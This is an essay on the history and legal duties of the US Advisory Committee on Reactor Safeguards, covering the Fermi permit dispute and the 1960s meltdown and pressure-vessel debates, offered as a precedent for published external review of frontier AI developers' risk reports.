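# The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards as a precedent for published safety advice on frontier AI

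## What the committee does and what the law requires

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) is a part-time committee of outside experts that advises the US nuclear regulator on reactor safety. Federal law requires it to review every application to build or run a commercial nuclear power plant and to report its findings. Its advice is not binding, so the regulator can disagree with the report and still grant the licence. However, the regulator cannot withhold the report from the public unless the contents are classified.

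That regulator is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It took over in 1975 from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Up to five commissioners, called "the Commission" below, head the NRC and make the final decisions. Under them, a permanent staff led by an Executive Director for Operations (EDO) carries out the main safety review of each application. The NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* describes the committee as independent of the staff and reporting directly to the Commission.

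The arrangement is relevant to a newer kind of document, the risk report. In a risk report, a frontier AI developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models) assesses the severe risks its models pose and whether its safeguards are sufficient. An external reviewer (a person or organisation outside the company) may examine the report or the evidence behind it, but the developer may be free to decide whether to publish the reviewer's opinion and whether to answer it. Reactor licensing has had rules on publication since 1957 and on replies since 1981, though the rule on replies covers much less than people tend to assume.

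### Who sits on the committee

Section 29 of the Atomic Energy Act (*Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards; composition; tenure; duties; compensation* in the U.S. Code) caps the committee at fifteen members. The Commission appoints members to four-year terms, and the Act does not limit the number of terms. Members elect their chairman and receive a daily fee plus expenses.

In 2026 the NRC advertised one vacancy on the committee in a Federal Register notice, *Request for Qualified Candidates for Appointment to the Advisory Committee*. It wanted a US citizen with long experience in several branches of nuclear safety. The new member would need a security clearance and would work about 100 days a year, and the NRC would pay for no more than 130 days.

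Under ACRS's *Bylaws* (2021), a panel of three (a senior NRC lawyer, the agency's committee management officer and the committee's executive director) rates the candidates for membership. The committee sees the ratings and makes its own recommendation, but the Commission decides whom to appoint and whether to give a member another term. On paper this is the weakest point in the committee's independence, since the Commission chooses its own advisers and can decline to reappoint them.

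Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in a field where most experts have worked for somebody who designs, runs or studies reactors. The NRC allows such people to serve, but it may require them to sell shares or give up contracts and grants before they take their seats. After that it relies on recusal. Under the 2021 bylaws, members could not review their own work or take part in a matter that could directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of a spouse, a minor child, an employer or a prospective employer. For a matter with named parties, such as a licence application, the bar extended to any organisation the member had served in the previous year, even as a consultant.

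ACRS's *Bylaws* (2026), which the committee approved in March of that year after an executive order had begun to narrow its work, replace most of this list with a reference to the agency's ethics training. They keep the procedure for handling conflicts. A member with a conflict may ask factual questions and correct misunderstandings, but may not argue the merits, contribute to the report or vote on it. The report should record who stood aside. The committee's chairman can waive the restrictions in writing after consulting the NRC's lawyers.

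The Federal Advisory Committee Act, the general law on outside advice to US agencies, also requires open meetings and periodic renewal of the committee's charter. The current charter runs until 2 December 2026, according to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2024).

### One application, step by step

On the traditional route, a company applies first for a construction permit to build a reactor and later for an operating licence to run it. The first application includes a preliminary safety analysis report, and the second includes a final one with far more technical detail. On a newer route, a single combined licence covers both construction and operation.

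The staff first examine the company's analysis, question the company and write a safety evaluation with their own conclusions. The committee works from both the company's documents and the staff's evaluation, which is usually still in draft. It often starts before the main application arrives, because companies submit "topical reports" on single subjects, such as a new fuel, in advance. ACRS (2024) advises its members to assume at the outset that they will review all the topical reports an applicant has planned, because everyone loses time if the committee first objects to a method after the staff have approved it and the applicant has built a safety case on it.

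Next, a subcommittee, whose quorum is two members, hears the staff and the applicant, takes public comments, and recommends whether the full committee should write a letter. Because the subcommittee has no authority to give advice itself, the NRC's regulations in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal rules) exempt its meetings from the open-meeting rules as long as the full committee reviews its recommendations. The committee still announces these meetings and generally holds them in public. The 2026 bylaws also let members meet the staff in closed session to gather information, including on matters the agency has not yet decided.

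The full committee normally meets every month except January and August. It announces its meetings in the Federal Register. A quorum is a majority of current members. The public may attend except during discussion of material that the law exempts from disclosure. Anyone may make a statement, although members usually listen without answering.

The lead member reads a draft letter aloud. After the main comments, the committee puts the text on a screen and edits it line by line, which its own guidance calls "time consuming and arduous". The staff and the applicant may correct facts during this process but may not negotiate the conclusions. Often the applicant has already seen the draft to check it for commercial secrets.

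Members who disagree with a committee letter must first try in good faith to persuade their colleagues. If that fails, they can write additional comments, which other members can endorse. The committee's staff attach the comments to the letter with the names of the members who wrote or endorsed them. In 2021, a member who disagreed with the majority's decision not to write a letter could write an individual report with help from the committee's staff. Under the 2026 bylaws, such a member may still send personal views to the Commission or its staff, but may not use committee resources to prepare the technical content.

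The finished document, the letter report, is typically 200 to 350 lines long, with conclusions and recommendations near the top. The 2024 guidance reserves "letter report" for documents sent to the Chair of the Commission and calls those sent to the EDO "letters"; the bylaws use "letter report" for both. The committee has no position until the full committee has approved a written report.

The NRC's Executive Director for Operations (EDO) normally replies to the committee's letters. The EDO's office logs each letter, assigns it to staff who know the subject and sets a due date, and the EDO signs the reply. Someone on the committee's side then checks it. *Analysis of EDO Response to ACRS Letter on the Final Draft NUREG-1852* (Junge, 2007) was sent to a subcommittee chairman four days after the EDO signed the reply, with both letters attached. *Analysis of EDO Response to ACRS Report* (Nourbakhsh,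 2007) is a similar analysis of a reply about research planning.

The Commission makes the final decision. According to the NRC's 2008 account of its procedures, commissioners normally had ten business days to vote on staff papers, and a Staff Requirements Memorandum recorded the outcome. The committee can also make its case to the commissioners in person. *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2010) records one such meeting, open to the public, on 5 November 2010.

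### The duty to review and the duty to publish

The obligations to review and report, to publish, and to reply come from different texts and cover different kinds of advice, though accounts of the committee tend to conflate them.

Two sections of the Atomic Energy Act set out the committee's duty to review. Section 29 directs it to review the safety studies and licence applications "referred to it", to advise the Commission on the hazards of proposed or existing reactors and the adequacy of proposed safety standards, and to do whatever else the Commission requests. Under the narrower and stricter section 182b, which appears in the U.S. Code under *License applications*, the committee "shall review each application" for a construction permit or operating licence for a commercial or testing facility. Since Congress amended that section in 1962, the committee has had to review changes to an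 existing permit or licence only when the Commission specifically refers them.

The same sentence of section 182b requires the committee to submit a report, which must go into the application's record and be "available to the public". Congress wrote this requirement in 1957, after the AEC had withheld the committee's doubts about the Fermi reactor. The only exception is for security-classified material. Neither the applicant nor the Commission can veto publication. The lack of an exception for commercial secrecy helps to explain why the committee makes sure its drafts contain no proprietary material before reading them out.

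This duty attaches to reports on applications. Section 29 has no publication clause, so the Act's guarantee does not reach a letter about, say, a draft safety standard or the quality of the NRC's research. Other rules fill most of the gap:

- For the renewal of an operating licence, the NRC's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, a regulation, requires both referral to the committee and publication of any report.
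- For certification of a standard reactor design, the NRC's *Referral to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* requires a report on the parts of the application that concern safety, with no publication clause of its own.
- For everything else, the committee's bylaws promise to release its reports unless the law restricts them.

In practice the public gets nearly all of the committee's advice. But only Congress can repeal section 182b, while the NRC can rewrite a regulation and two-thirds of the committee's members can amend its bylaws.

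Section 182b also does not specify what the Commission must do with a report. The next subsection forbids the Commission to issue a commercial power licence until it has published notice of the application and four weeks have passed. Congress attached no such condition to the committee's report. Issuing a licence with no report in the record would be hard to reconcile with the mandatory wording of section 182b, but the Commission can ignore every recommendation in a report and still comply with the section.

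### Must the regulator respond?

For most of the committee's advice, no binding text requires the NRC to respond, though people who describe the committee often say that the NRC "must respond." Neither section 29 nor section 182b mentions a reply.

Section 2.809 of Title 10, a regulation the NRC adopted in 1981 after the Three Mile Island accident, requires the Commission to answer some of the committee's recommendations. It applies when the committee recommends that the Commission "initiate rulemaking in a particular area", that is, start work on a new or changed regulation. The Commission must answer in writing within 90 days and state whether it will implement the recommendation, study it or defer action. If it rejects or defers the recommendation, it must give reasons. After sending its answer to the committee, the NRC posts the recommendation and the answer on its website.

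This rule is strong within its scope, since it sets a deadline, requires reasons and requires publication of both sides. But it covers only recommendations to start a rulemaking, so section 2.809 does not apply to a report that a particular reactor needs a stronger containment. A second paragraph requires the staff to give the committee a chance to advise while they are drafting a safety rule, but it does not require a reply to that advice. The regulation was still in force on 6 August 2026.

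The duty to publish and the duty to answer therefore rarely apply to the same advice. A statute requires the committee's reports on licence applications to be published, but the agency has no binding duty to answer them. It must answer the committee's proposals for new rules, under a regulation that it wrote itself.

Replies to the rest depend on habit and internal agreement. In its 2024 guidance, the committee assumes that the NRC "will formally respond to each letter", and asks members to add a sentence when they do not want a response, to save the agency effort. That expectation rests on an agreement between the EDO and the committee's executive director. In *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Office of the Executive Director for Operations*, Borchardt (2009) circulated the revised agreement within the agency and noted that his office would continue to assign the committee's correspondence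 "for direct reply, as appropriate". The words "as appropriate" leave the decision with the EDO. Neither the 2021 nor the 2026 bylaws mention any duty to reply, which is unsurprising because a committee's bylaws cannot bind the agency it advises.

The agreement matters in daily work. When ACRS asked in 2014 for an agency-wide process for reviewing interim staff guidance, the NRC (2014) replied that it would re-emphasise the existing agreement to the offices concerned. But either side can reopen the agreement, and the EDO and the committee had already revised it in 2001 and 2009.

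So "must respond" is wrong as a general statement of law. It is a much more accurate description of what the NRC usually does, and readers can check this against the agency's own index of letters.

### How long replies took in 2010

The NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) 2010 Letter Reports* lists 61 letters between 17 February and 20 December of that year, with a column for the EDO's response. Subtracting one date from the other gives the interval. A selection:

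| Subject of the letter | Letter | Reply | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft guidance on containment accident pressure | 19 May | 10 June | 22 |
| Licence renewal, Cooper Nuclear Station | 26 October | 23 November | 28 |
| Draft final rule on loss-of-coolant accidents | 20 October | 19 November | 30 |
| Licence renewal, Duane Arnold | 26 October | 26 November | 31 |
| Certification of the ESBWR reactor design | 20 October | 22 November | 33 |
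| Closure of design acceptance criteria | 9 August | 7 October | 59 |
| Quality of selected NRC research projects | 15 November | 25 January 2011 | 71 |

Thirty of the 61 entries have a usable reply date. These replies took between 22 and 71 days, and half came within 33 days. All met the 90-day deadline in section 2.809, though most of these letters concerned guidance, individual plants or research, where that deadline did not apply.

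Another 24 entries are marked "No Response Required", nearly all of them for routine guidance documents. That leaves seven with no usable date. One is the report on changes to the AP1000 reactor design, where the listed reply is dated ten months before the letter, presumably because of a typing error. Most of the others are blank, which may mean that nobody replied or only that nobody filled in the column. On this evidence, replying was a regular practice, but it could not be enforced.

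As the column heading indicates, the replies come from the EDO, even where the committee had written to the Chairman of the Commission. The EDO heads the staff whose work the committee has just reviewed, although Section 2.809 puts the duty to answer on the Commission.

### Reading one exchange

Design acceptance criteria allow the NRC to approve a reactor before the company has finished designing certain parts of it. The company completes the design later, and the NRC checks the result against the criteria, a step called closure. On 9 August 2010, the committee sent the Commission's Chairman a report advising how to carry out closure for digital instruments and controls. The EDO replied 59 days later, on 7 October.

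Abdel-Khalik (2010), the committee's chairman, then replied point by point in *Response to the October 7, 2010, EDO Letter*. The staff had accepted that closure takes expert judgment, that inspectors should be specialists in the area concerned, and that it is better to close the criteria early. The committee had also recommended that the scope and depth of the evaluation be consistent. The wording in the EDO's letter was somewhat different, but the staff had adopted the committee's wording by the time they briefed the Commission on 5 November.

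The remaining recommendation was that the committee should independently assess closure. The staff offered it only a review of the pilot inspection. Abdel-Khalik recorded this as "a point of disagreement" and argued the case again. He wrote that the pilot would probably involve many changes, so the second application would be the first real trial of the finished process. The committee therefore wanted to follow at least the first few applications and report on each. He added that it did not want any part in the later checks that the equipment as built matches the approved design.

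Abdel-Khalik described closure as functionally equivalent to the final review of a complete design before an operating licence. On the traditional route, section 182b requires a report from the committee at that stage. If the NRC moved the substance of the review until after licensing, the statutory duty would no longer cover it, and the committee would have to ask the staff for a role it had previously held by law.

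The committee could ask because the exchange of letters had no fixed end. It had done the same earlier that year over a review plan for fuel-cycle facilities, writing in February, receiving a reply in April, and answering that reply in June. The EDO's office logged the new letter, dated 9 November, on 10 November and gave the Office of New Reactors until 10 December to draft an answer for the EDO's signature. The index dates the reply to 10 December.

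## The 1956 Fermi letter and the duty to publish

For their first ten years, the committee and its forerunners advised the AEC in private. The AEC set up the first, the Reactor Safeguard Committee, in 1947, with the physicist Edward Teller as chairman. It reported to the general manager, who ran the agency's staff. Mazuzan and Walker note in *Controlling the Atom* (1984), their history for the NRC, that the Commission welcomed frank comments but would not consult the committee on how to weigh safety against the rest of the reactor programme, because it considered that decision its own.

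Reactors were too new for anyone to learn from past accidents, and Teller thought a single accident in the wrong place could endanger a city. The committee therefore asked designers to imagine the worst accident they could and to show that their safety equipment would prevent it. Members then tried to think of a worse one, and if they succeeded, they judged the designer's analysis inadequate. Teller's friends called the group the "Committee for Reactor Prevention". One engineer on the committee objected that safeguards should rest on experience, and resigned after the first meeting.

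In 1950 the AEC added a second group, the Industrial Committee on Reactor Location Problems, to consider matters such as population density, property values and earthquakes. The AEC merged the two groups in July 1953 to form the ACRS, under C. Rogers McCullough of the Monsanto Chemical Company.

The next year Congress let private companies build and run reactors under licence. The committee's part-time members could not keep up with the work, so in April 1955 the AEC created its own staff to evaluate hazards. McCullough took a senior post over that staff in late summer 1956 and remained the committee's chairman, which worried some members. No law prevented this, since the committee existed only because the AEC wanted it.

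### The letter of 6 June 1956

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company (PRDC), a consortium led by Detroit Edison, applied for a permit to build a reactor at Lagoona Beach on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. The company later named the reactor after the physicist Enrico Fermi. It was to be a fast breeder, which uses fast neutrons to turn uranium-238 into plutonium at least as quickly as it consumes its fuel. Its coolant would be liquid sodium, which carries heat away well but can burn or explode on contact with air or water.

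The main technical worry was the temperature coefficient, which describes how the chain reaction responds to heat. In a stable design the reaction slows as the core gets hotter, but researchers had found that under some conditions it sped up in EBR-I, a small government breeder in Idaho. On 29 November 1955 they ran an experiment they knew might melt the core. The operator began the shutdown with a slower mechanism than the chief scientist intended, and part of the core melted within two seconds. Researchers later traced the surge to fuel rods bending in the heat. The AEC was designing a larger breeder, EBR-II, but did not expect to run it until 1959.

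The committee met on 3 June 1956, and McCullough sent its conclusions to the general manager three days later. Members knew of no facts or calculations showing that the reactor would be unsafe, but they found "insufficient information" to give assurance that it could run at Lagoona Beach without danger to the public. They doubted that the company would have enough data by the time it planned to apply for an operating licence, and thought it "impossible to say" whether faster research by the AEC would solve the problem.

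The committee wanted a clear demonstration that the new design could not have a temperature coefficient as large as EBR-I's. It also wanted evidence that melted fuel could not collect into a new critical mass and breach the containment building. It urged the AEC to put more effort into EBR-II and, if doubts about containment remained, to make it a true prototype of PRDC's reactor.

The letter was unanimous, but the members were not equally worried. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard professor who led the subcommittee on the project, met the AEC staff on 21 June. He said he was about 95% confident that the research would settle matters, but that some colleagues' confidence was as low as 50%. Some wanted a prototype at a remote site whatever the experiments showed. Brooks did not know whether the AEC should issue the permit. He thought the committee should take the most cautious position on the hazard,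 and the Commission should then decide how much risk to accept. This division of labour is reasonable, but outsiders can judge the Commission's choice only if they can see the committee's position.

### Who could read it

Harold Price, who ran the AEC's licensing division, gave PRDC a copy of the letter almost at once, in mid-June. On 28 June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House appropriations subcommittee that he would attend the ground-breaking on 8 August, although the Commission had not yet decided on the permit. Congress learned of the letter the next day, when Commissioner Thomas Murray, who often clashed with Strauss, read the safeguards committee's conclusions into the record to support a request for more research funds. He also told Senator Clinton Anderson about them.

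Anderson chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress and had a legal right to be kept "fully and currently informed". He asked for the letter on 9 July. The AEC sent it on 13 July, asking the Joint Committee to treat it as "administratively confidential", and the Joint Committee returned it. Anderson then told the governor of Michigan, G. Mennen Williams, what the letter contained. When Williams asked for a copy, the AEC's general manager, Kenneth Fields, refused and instead offered a meeting and the public documents on the application.

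The Commission had several reasons for keeping the letter internal:

- It told the Joint Committee that disclosing advice still under review would damage the independence of its staff and advisers and make their advice less valuable. Commissioner Willard Libby later added that good people might not serve if their individual positions became public.
- Price thought that outsiders would misread the letter. He had changed his own reading of it after talking to committee members, and said that the staff and the committee normally argued over conditions until both were satisfied.
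- Fields feared that companies applying for licences would doubt the AEC's ability to keep a confidence.
- Libby foresaw trouble whenever the Commission had to decide against its advisers.
- Strauss did not want a precedent that would help Congress obtain papers on other subjects, such as weapons testing.

The advisers themselves gave some support to the argument about candour. When McCullough telephoned the members that autumn about some of their other reports, they agreed to give them to the Joint Committee, but most opposed doing so regularly. Brooks had also been franker in private than the committee was in its letter, which did not mention how far members' confidence varied. The other arguments were weaker. The AEC could have dealt with misreadings by publishing an explanation alongside the letter. PRDC had little reason to complain about a breach of confidence over advice that the AEC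 had already given it. Libby's worry about overruling the committee in public was close to being an argument for publication, since outsiders most need to know what the advisers thought when the AEC overrules them.

Anderson argued that Congress, state and local governments, and people living near a reactor had an overriding interest in knowing its hazards. His colleague Chet Holifield wanted safety judgments kept apart from the AEC's promotional work. Both men also had political motives. Democrats on the Joint Committee wanted the government to build power reactors, while Strauss favoured private companies. Strauss and Anderson had also feuded for years.

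The letter became public in October 1956. By then, three trade unions had challenged the permit and accused the AEC of suppressing the committee's advice. The commissioners had also learned that Price had given PRDC a copy, and they conceded to the Joint Committee that their request for confidentiality "was a mistake".

### The conditional permit

On 11 July, while the AEC was arguing with Congress, PRDC responded to the committee's advice by amending its application. It accepted responsibility for the reactor's safety and proposed many of the tests the committee had recommended.

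The AEC staff then recommended a construction permit. They agreed with the committee that nobody could yet assure safe operation, but they were more optimistic about further research. They expected PRDC to solve the problems before it received an operating licence, though perhaps later than it planned, and they thought the containment could withstand the worst credible accident. If the research failed, the AEC could refuse the licence and PRDC would lose its investment.

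The Commission voted on 1 August. Murray asked McCullough whether the committee had changed its views since June. McCullough said it had not, and Murray voted against the permit. Strauss, Libby and Harold Vance voted for it. Vance admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit before an applicant had met reasonable safety requirements, but he thought the chances of solving the problems were good and that waiting might delay an important programme. He asked for the word "conditional" in both the permit and the press release. The AEC's regulations already made the permit conditional, so the word gave the public no extra protection. Murray wanted the press release to mention the split vote, but the other three refused. The AEC issued the permit on 4 August.

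The committee's advice therefore influenced the company's test programme, the AEC's research and the wording of the permit, but it did not delay construction. A week after the vote, McCullough told his colleagues that the Commission had not gone against their advice, and called the outcome "temporarily a happy solution". His reading is defensible, since the committee had never told the AEC to refuse a permit. But people in Detroit and Toledo could not compare the full letter with the decision until October, two months after the AEC made it.

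### How Congress wrote the duty

Anderson accused the AEC of "star chamber" proceedings and had the Joint Committee's staff study three reforms: holding public hearings on every application, publishing safety reports, and separating the AEC's regulatory work from its promotional work.

The AEC tried to make legislation unnecessary. In December 1956 it decided to publish a notice before issuing a permit, with a staff memorandum explaining why the application seemed satisfactory. Anyone with a sufficient interest could then request a hearing. Price preferred to publish summaries of this kind and keep the committee's own reports private. Under his approach the public would have learned much more about each reactor, but from summaries written by the agency that wanted to approve it.

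In September 1956 David Toll, a lawyer on the Joint Committee's staff who was preparing a study, asked for the advisory committee's reports on two less controversial reactors. The AEC resisted until at least late November, then released them as an exception that would set no precedent. Toll's study, ready in March 1957, set out the arguments on both sides. But he suggested that Congress could establish the advisory committee by law and specify when it must review an application and publish a report.

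On 21 March Anderson introduced a bill to do this. Fields objected that the AEC would lose authority over the committee's organisation, that publication would add to members' work and make them less candid, and that compulsory hearings could delay licences.

Anderson overcame this opposition by attaching his proposals to a bill the AEC needed. Under the Price-Anderson bill, the government would cover claims from a reactor accident beyond what private insurers would pay. Francis McCune of General Electric testified that without it his company would stop work on the Dresden nuclear station in Illinois. The AEC could not easily fight Anderson's amendments without endangering the insurance scheme. The Joint Committee approved the combined bill on 9 May 1957, and the amendments became law later that year.

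Nuclear News' *The enduring legacy of ACRS* (2023) presents the legislation as an attempt to prevent the AEC from repeating its conduct in the PRDC case. It made three changes:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The committee's status | The AEC had created the committee and could reorganise it | The committee existed by law |
| Its reports on licence applications | The AEC decided whether to release them | The public had a right to see them |
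| Hearings on reactor applications | The AEC could hold one on request or on its own initiative | The AEC had to hold one on every application |

Congress did not split the AEC, so the agency kept both its roles. The committee soon began writing under the new law. In *National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA)*, a letter of 5 November 1957 about a test reactor in Ohio, the committee identified the document as its report under section 182 of the amended Act.

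Secrecy led to the duty to publish only because Murray disclosed advice that his colleagues wanted to keep private and Anderson could use a bill that the AEC badly needed. If all the commissioners had agreed about the reactor, Congress might not have learned of the letter until much later, if at all.

### The court challenge

The three unions that challenged the permit, including the United Automobile Workers, had many members around Detroit and Toledo. They filed their petitions on 31 August 1956, and the AEC agreed to hold its first public hearing on the safety of a reactor. The hearing ran intermittently from January to August 1957, while PRDC continued building the reactor.

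The unions' lawyer, Benjamin Sigal, cross-examined four members of the committee. All four stood by the 1956 letter but added that experiments were under way and more information was available. In December 1958 the Commission upheld the permit and required PRDC to report regularly on its safety research and finances. Two of the commissioners wrote that the letter meant only that existing knowledge could not support an "absolute guarantee" of safety. This overstated what the committee had asked for, which was assurance that the reactor would not endanger the public. The letter was public by then, so anyone could check the commissioners' reading against it.

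In June 1960 a federal appeals court ruled two to one that the permit was illegal. The majority held that the AEC had to make the same safety finding before construction as before operation, and that it needed compelling reasons to allow a reactor near a large population. The Supreme Court reversed the decision on 12 June 1961, by seven votes to two. Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that the AEC needed to make some safety finding before construction, but could leave the definitive one until it considered an operating licence. He also rejected the requirement for compelling reasons.

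Justice William Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, argued in dissent that once a company had spent millions on a reactor, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". The unions had also raised this worry, and the AEC replied that PRDC knew the risk and was building at its own expense. The Court left it to the AEC to decide whether the reactor was safe.

### The fuel melting of 1966

The committee withdrew its doubts the following year, this time in public. In its *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962), it recalled its earlier letters and wrote that data gathered since then had removed its reservations. It cited experience with fast reactors in Britain and the Soviet Union and with two new cores in EBR-I, along with better information on temperature coefficients, fuel bending and containment. The reactors it listed as already running did not include EBR-II, which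 it had wanted as a possible prototype. The committee supported operation at up to 1 megawatt of heat, a tiny fraction of the planned power, and in November 1964 it approved up to 200 megawatts.

On 5 October 1966 some of the reactor's fuel melted. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969) reviewed plans to restart the reactor. The letter does not state what caused the melting, but it describes changes meant to prevent a similar incident, including guards where sodium coolant entered the fuel assemblies in the high-pressure part of the core. This suggests that something had obstructed the coolant flow.

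If so, the accident did not confirm the main technical doubt of 1956, that the chain reaction might speed up as the core grew hotter. It fits better with a warning Brooks sent separately to the committee's executive secretary that June. He wrote that new technologies bring surprises, many of them in apparently trivial details that can still affect safety, and that running a prototype was the best way to find them. The AEC had let PRDC build its reactor without a prototype. But the committee had approved full-power operation two years before the accident, so the melting counts against the committee's later confidence as well as the AEC's 1956 decision.

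## Pressure vessels and core meltdown, 1965 to 1968

Fermi was a small reactor, with a capacity of about 65 megawatts of electricity. By the time its fuel melted, American utilities were ordering much larger plants cooled by ordinary water. Commonwealth Edison planned one of 715 megawatts at its Dresden site in Illinois, and Consolidated Edison planned one of 916 megawatts at Indian Point, about 30 miles from New York City. The committee had to decide whether safety features it had accepted in smaller reactors would still protect the public.

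### How a meltdown could breach containment

The core of a water-cooled reactor sits inside a pressure vessel, a steel container that in the 1960s had walls three to ten inches thick. Water flows through the vessel to carry off the core's heat. The vessel and its pipes stand inside a containment building, which is meant to hold any radioactive material that escapes from them.

Reactor fuel continues to give off heat after the chain reaction stops because the radioactive material in it is still decaying. If a large pipe breaks, the water that removes this heat can rush out, which is called a loss-of-coolant accident. An emergency core cooling system must then spray or flood the core with fresh water before the fuel melts.

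Experts were confident that a smaller reactor's containment building would hold even if emergency cooling failed and the fuel melted through the vessel. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) explains that larger plants weakened this confidence because their cores produced more decay heat and manufacturers had not enlarged the containment building in proportion. Molten fuel might melt through the thick concrete floor and sink into the ground, which became known as the "China syndrome" because the fuel would be heading towards China. It might also cause a chemical explosion, or a steam explosion if it met water.

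Until then, the AEC had counted the containment building as an independent last barrier. If a meltdown could break it, public safety would depend on emergency cooling that nobody had tested under the conditions of a major accident.

Experts only gradually recognised the link between a core meltdown and a loss of containment. David Okrent, a nuclear physicist who chaired the committee in 1966 and later wrote a history of reactor regulation, searched old reports and letters for the first mention of it. According to Jordan (1983), in *Book Reviews*, Okrent found minutes from November 1965 that still treated the two as independent events. By June 1966 a subcommittee was discussing what would happen if a large amount of molten fuel reached the containment building.

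### Dresden 2 and the pressure-vessel letter

The committee had earlier worried that the pressure vessel might burst. A large rupture could drain the core and disable the safety systems at the same time. It could also throw fragments, or even the vessel's lid, through the containment wall. Designers made no provision for such a rupture because they did not consider it credible.

Members had doubts because neutrons from the core might weaken the steel over the years, larger reactors needed thicker walls, and nobody regularly inspected the vessels of operating reactors. Nuclear News adds that a very large heat exchanger had failed during a manufacturer's test in 1964.

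The matter became acute with the second reactor planned for Dresden, a rural Illinois site 14 miles from Joliet and 40 from Chicago. Okrent pressed General Electric, which would build the reactor, on what would happen if the pressure vessel ruptured. A company representative said the containment could withstand a partial break in the vessel but not a complete one. Committee members disagreed about whether a complete break was credible. They found the design acceptable for a rural site, but did not want companies to cite their approval as a precedent for building near cities.

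They settled the disagreement with a report in favour of building Dresden 2 and a general letter to Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, both dated 24 November 1965. In the letter, *Reactor Pressure Vessels* (1965), the committee agreed with industry that a sudden major failure was very unlikely. It asked for better stress analysis and better inspection during manufacture and in service. It also wanted future designs to limit the damage if a vessel did burst. Flying debris should not be able to pierce containment, and the core cooling should work even if the vessel had moved or broken. If designers could not rule out a breach, they should find another way to prevent a large release of radioactivity.

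The committee put its most serious doubt in a general letter, separate from the Dresden 2 report. The 1957 legal duty to publish covered the report but not the letter.

The AEC published the letter anyway. For the first time, it attached its own statement, saying it was already expanding its safety research and would continue to judge each reactor case by case. Companies were openly hostile. A spokesman for Babcock and Wilcox, which made pressure vessels, said that the possibility of a massive failure "has been reduced to zero". Another industry representative complained about the committee: "We always have to prove-they can just think, opine." The complaint had some merit, because the committee did not have to pay for delays and redesigns. But because it did not issue licences, the committee was also freer to question assumptions that suited both the AEC and the manufacturers.

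The staff acted on the advice about manufacture and inspection. It warned companies that it would check whether each design allowed a careful search for cracks, and in August 1967 it issued detailed criteria to supplement the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' vessel code. The AEC normally left such detail to outside engineering bodies. The society's spokesmen called the criteria too prescriptive, but the society later adopted several of them.

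The request for designs that could survive a rupture produced no results. The committee saw such features as a condition for building near cities. The staff replied that if they required any of these features in a city, they would have to require them everywhere, and since they opposed city sites for the time being, they saw no urgent need for them. By July 1968 the committee had drafted another letter, which welcomed the progress on manufacture and inspection and asked for "substantial additional measures" at more populous sites. It never sent the letter, and Walker found no explanation. Okrent made the same point publicly in comments he added to the committee's report on the Zion plant in Illinois.

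### Dresden 3 and Indian Point 2

The third Dresden reactor was to be a copy of the second, and one member, Theos Thompson, expected the committee to have "a very easy time" with it. But in June 1966 members asked what a melted core would do to the plant, and neither Commonwealth Edison nor General Electric had a satisfactory answer. The committee put off its decisions on both Dresden 3 and Indian Point 2 until it knew more.

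The manufacturers responded by changing their designs. By August General Electric had offered an additional system to flood the core and an automatic way to lower the reactor's pressure, since low-pressure pumps cannot force water into a vessel at high pressure. It also agreed to add the flooding system to Dresden 2, which was already under construction. For Indian Point 2, Westinghouse proposed two independent flooding systems and a "core catcher", a water-cooled structure beneath the vessel to catch and solidify molten fuel, though it did not regard the core catcher as a proven safeguard. Later that year, according to Nuclear News, Westinghouse introduced accumulators, pressurised tanks that can discharge water into the reactor without a pump.

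The committee reported in favour of Dresden 3 and Indian Point 2 on 16 August 1966. In its Dresden 3 report, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1966) concluded that the outstanding items "can be resolved during construction". The Indian Point 2 report, now in the NRC's online collection, has the same wording.

That confidence was conditional. For Indian Point 2, the ACRS wanted the emergency cooling systems to deliver more water, and asked to review their final design before the company made "irrevocable commitments" to build them. The AEC licensing board that heard the case noted that the committee had not expressed this concern in earlier reports. On 3 October the board nevertheless directed the staff to issue a provisional construction permit, reasoning that applicants kept the committee informed "as a matter of practice" and would continue to do so.

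In September 1967 Elizabeth Hogan, a freelance writer critical of nuclear power, quoted the Advisory Committee's conditions to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and asked whether Consolidated Edison was "absolutely obliged" to submit the designs in time. She could ask because the Advisory Committee's report was public, but publication did not make the conditions legally binding.

The committee did follow the matter up, mostly in meetings. At one after March 1968, it agreed with Consolidated Edison that the core catcher "need not be an essential engineered safety feature". According to the same committee record, it was decided after discussion with the company that no letter report was required. The core catcher was the only device either manufacturer had offered for dealing with fuel that had melted through the vessel, and the committee dropped it as a requirement without a report explaining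 why.

### The letter the committee held back

As with Dresden 2, members had agreed to pair their approval of the two plants with a general letter. Okrent and two colleagues, Harry Monson and Nunzio Palladino, had drafted it by mid-August 1966. They accepted that a meltdown combined with a failure of emergency cooling was improbable, but they urged the AEC to make emergency cooling more reliable and to find ways for a reactor to withstand a meltdown if that cooling failed. They wanted "a high state of development" within two years, and they thought it prudent to give the public greater protection, particularly near cities.

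In 1965 the AEC had complained that the committee had given it no warning of the pressure-vessel letter. This time the committee showed its draft to Harold Price, who had given PRDC the Fermi letter ten years earlier, and Price forwarded it to the Commission. On 8 September the commissioners asked the committee to withhold the letter. Some opposition to Indian Point 2 had already developed, and the commissioners and staff said the letter "might lead to misunderstanding by the public". Seaborg also feared harm to the industry. He proposed a task force on meltdowns and emergency cooling, and asked the committee to delay its letter until the task force had reported.

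Some members protested that they had approved the two plants on the understanding that the letter would go out, but the committee agreed to the request. Members thought the task force was a good idea and hoped the draft had already impressed the AEC. They also worried that acting in haste would support companies' complaints that the committee was capricious or hostile to reactors.

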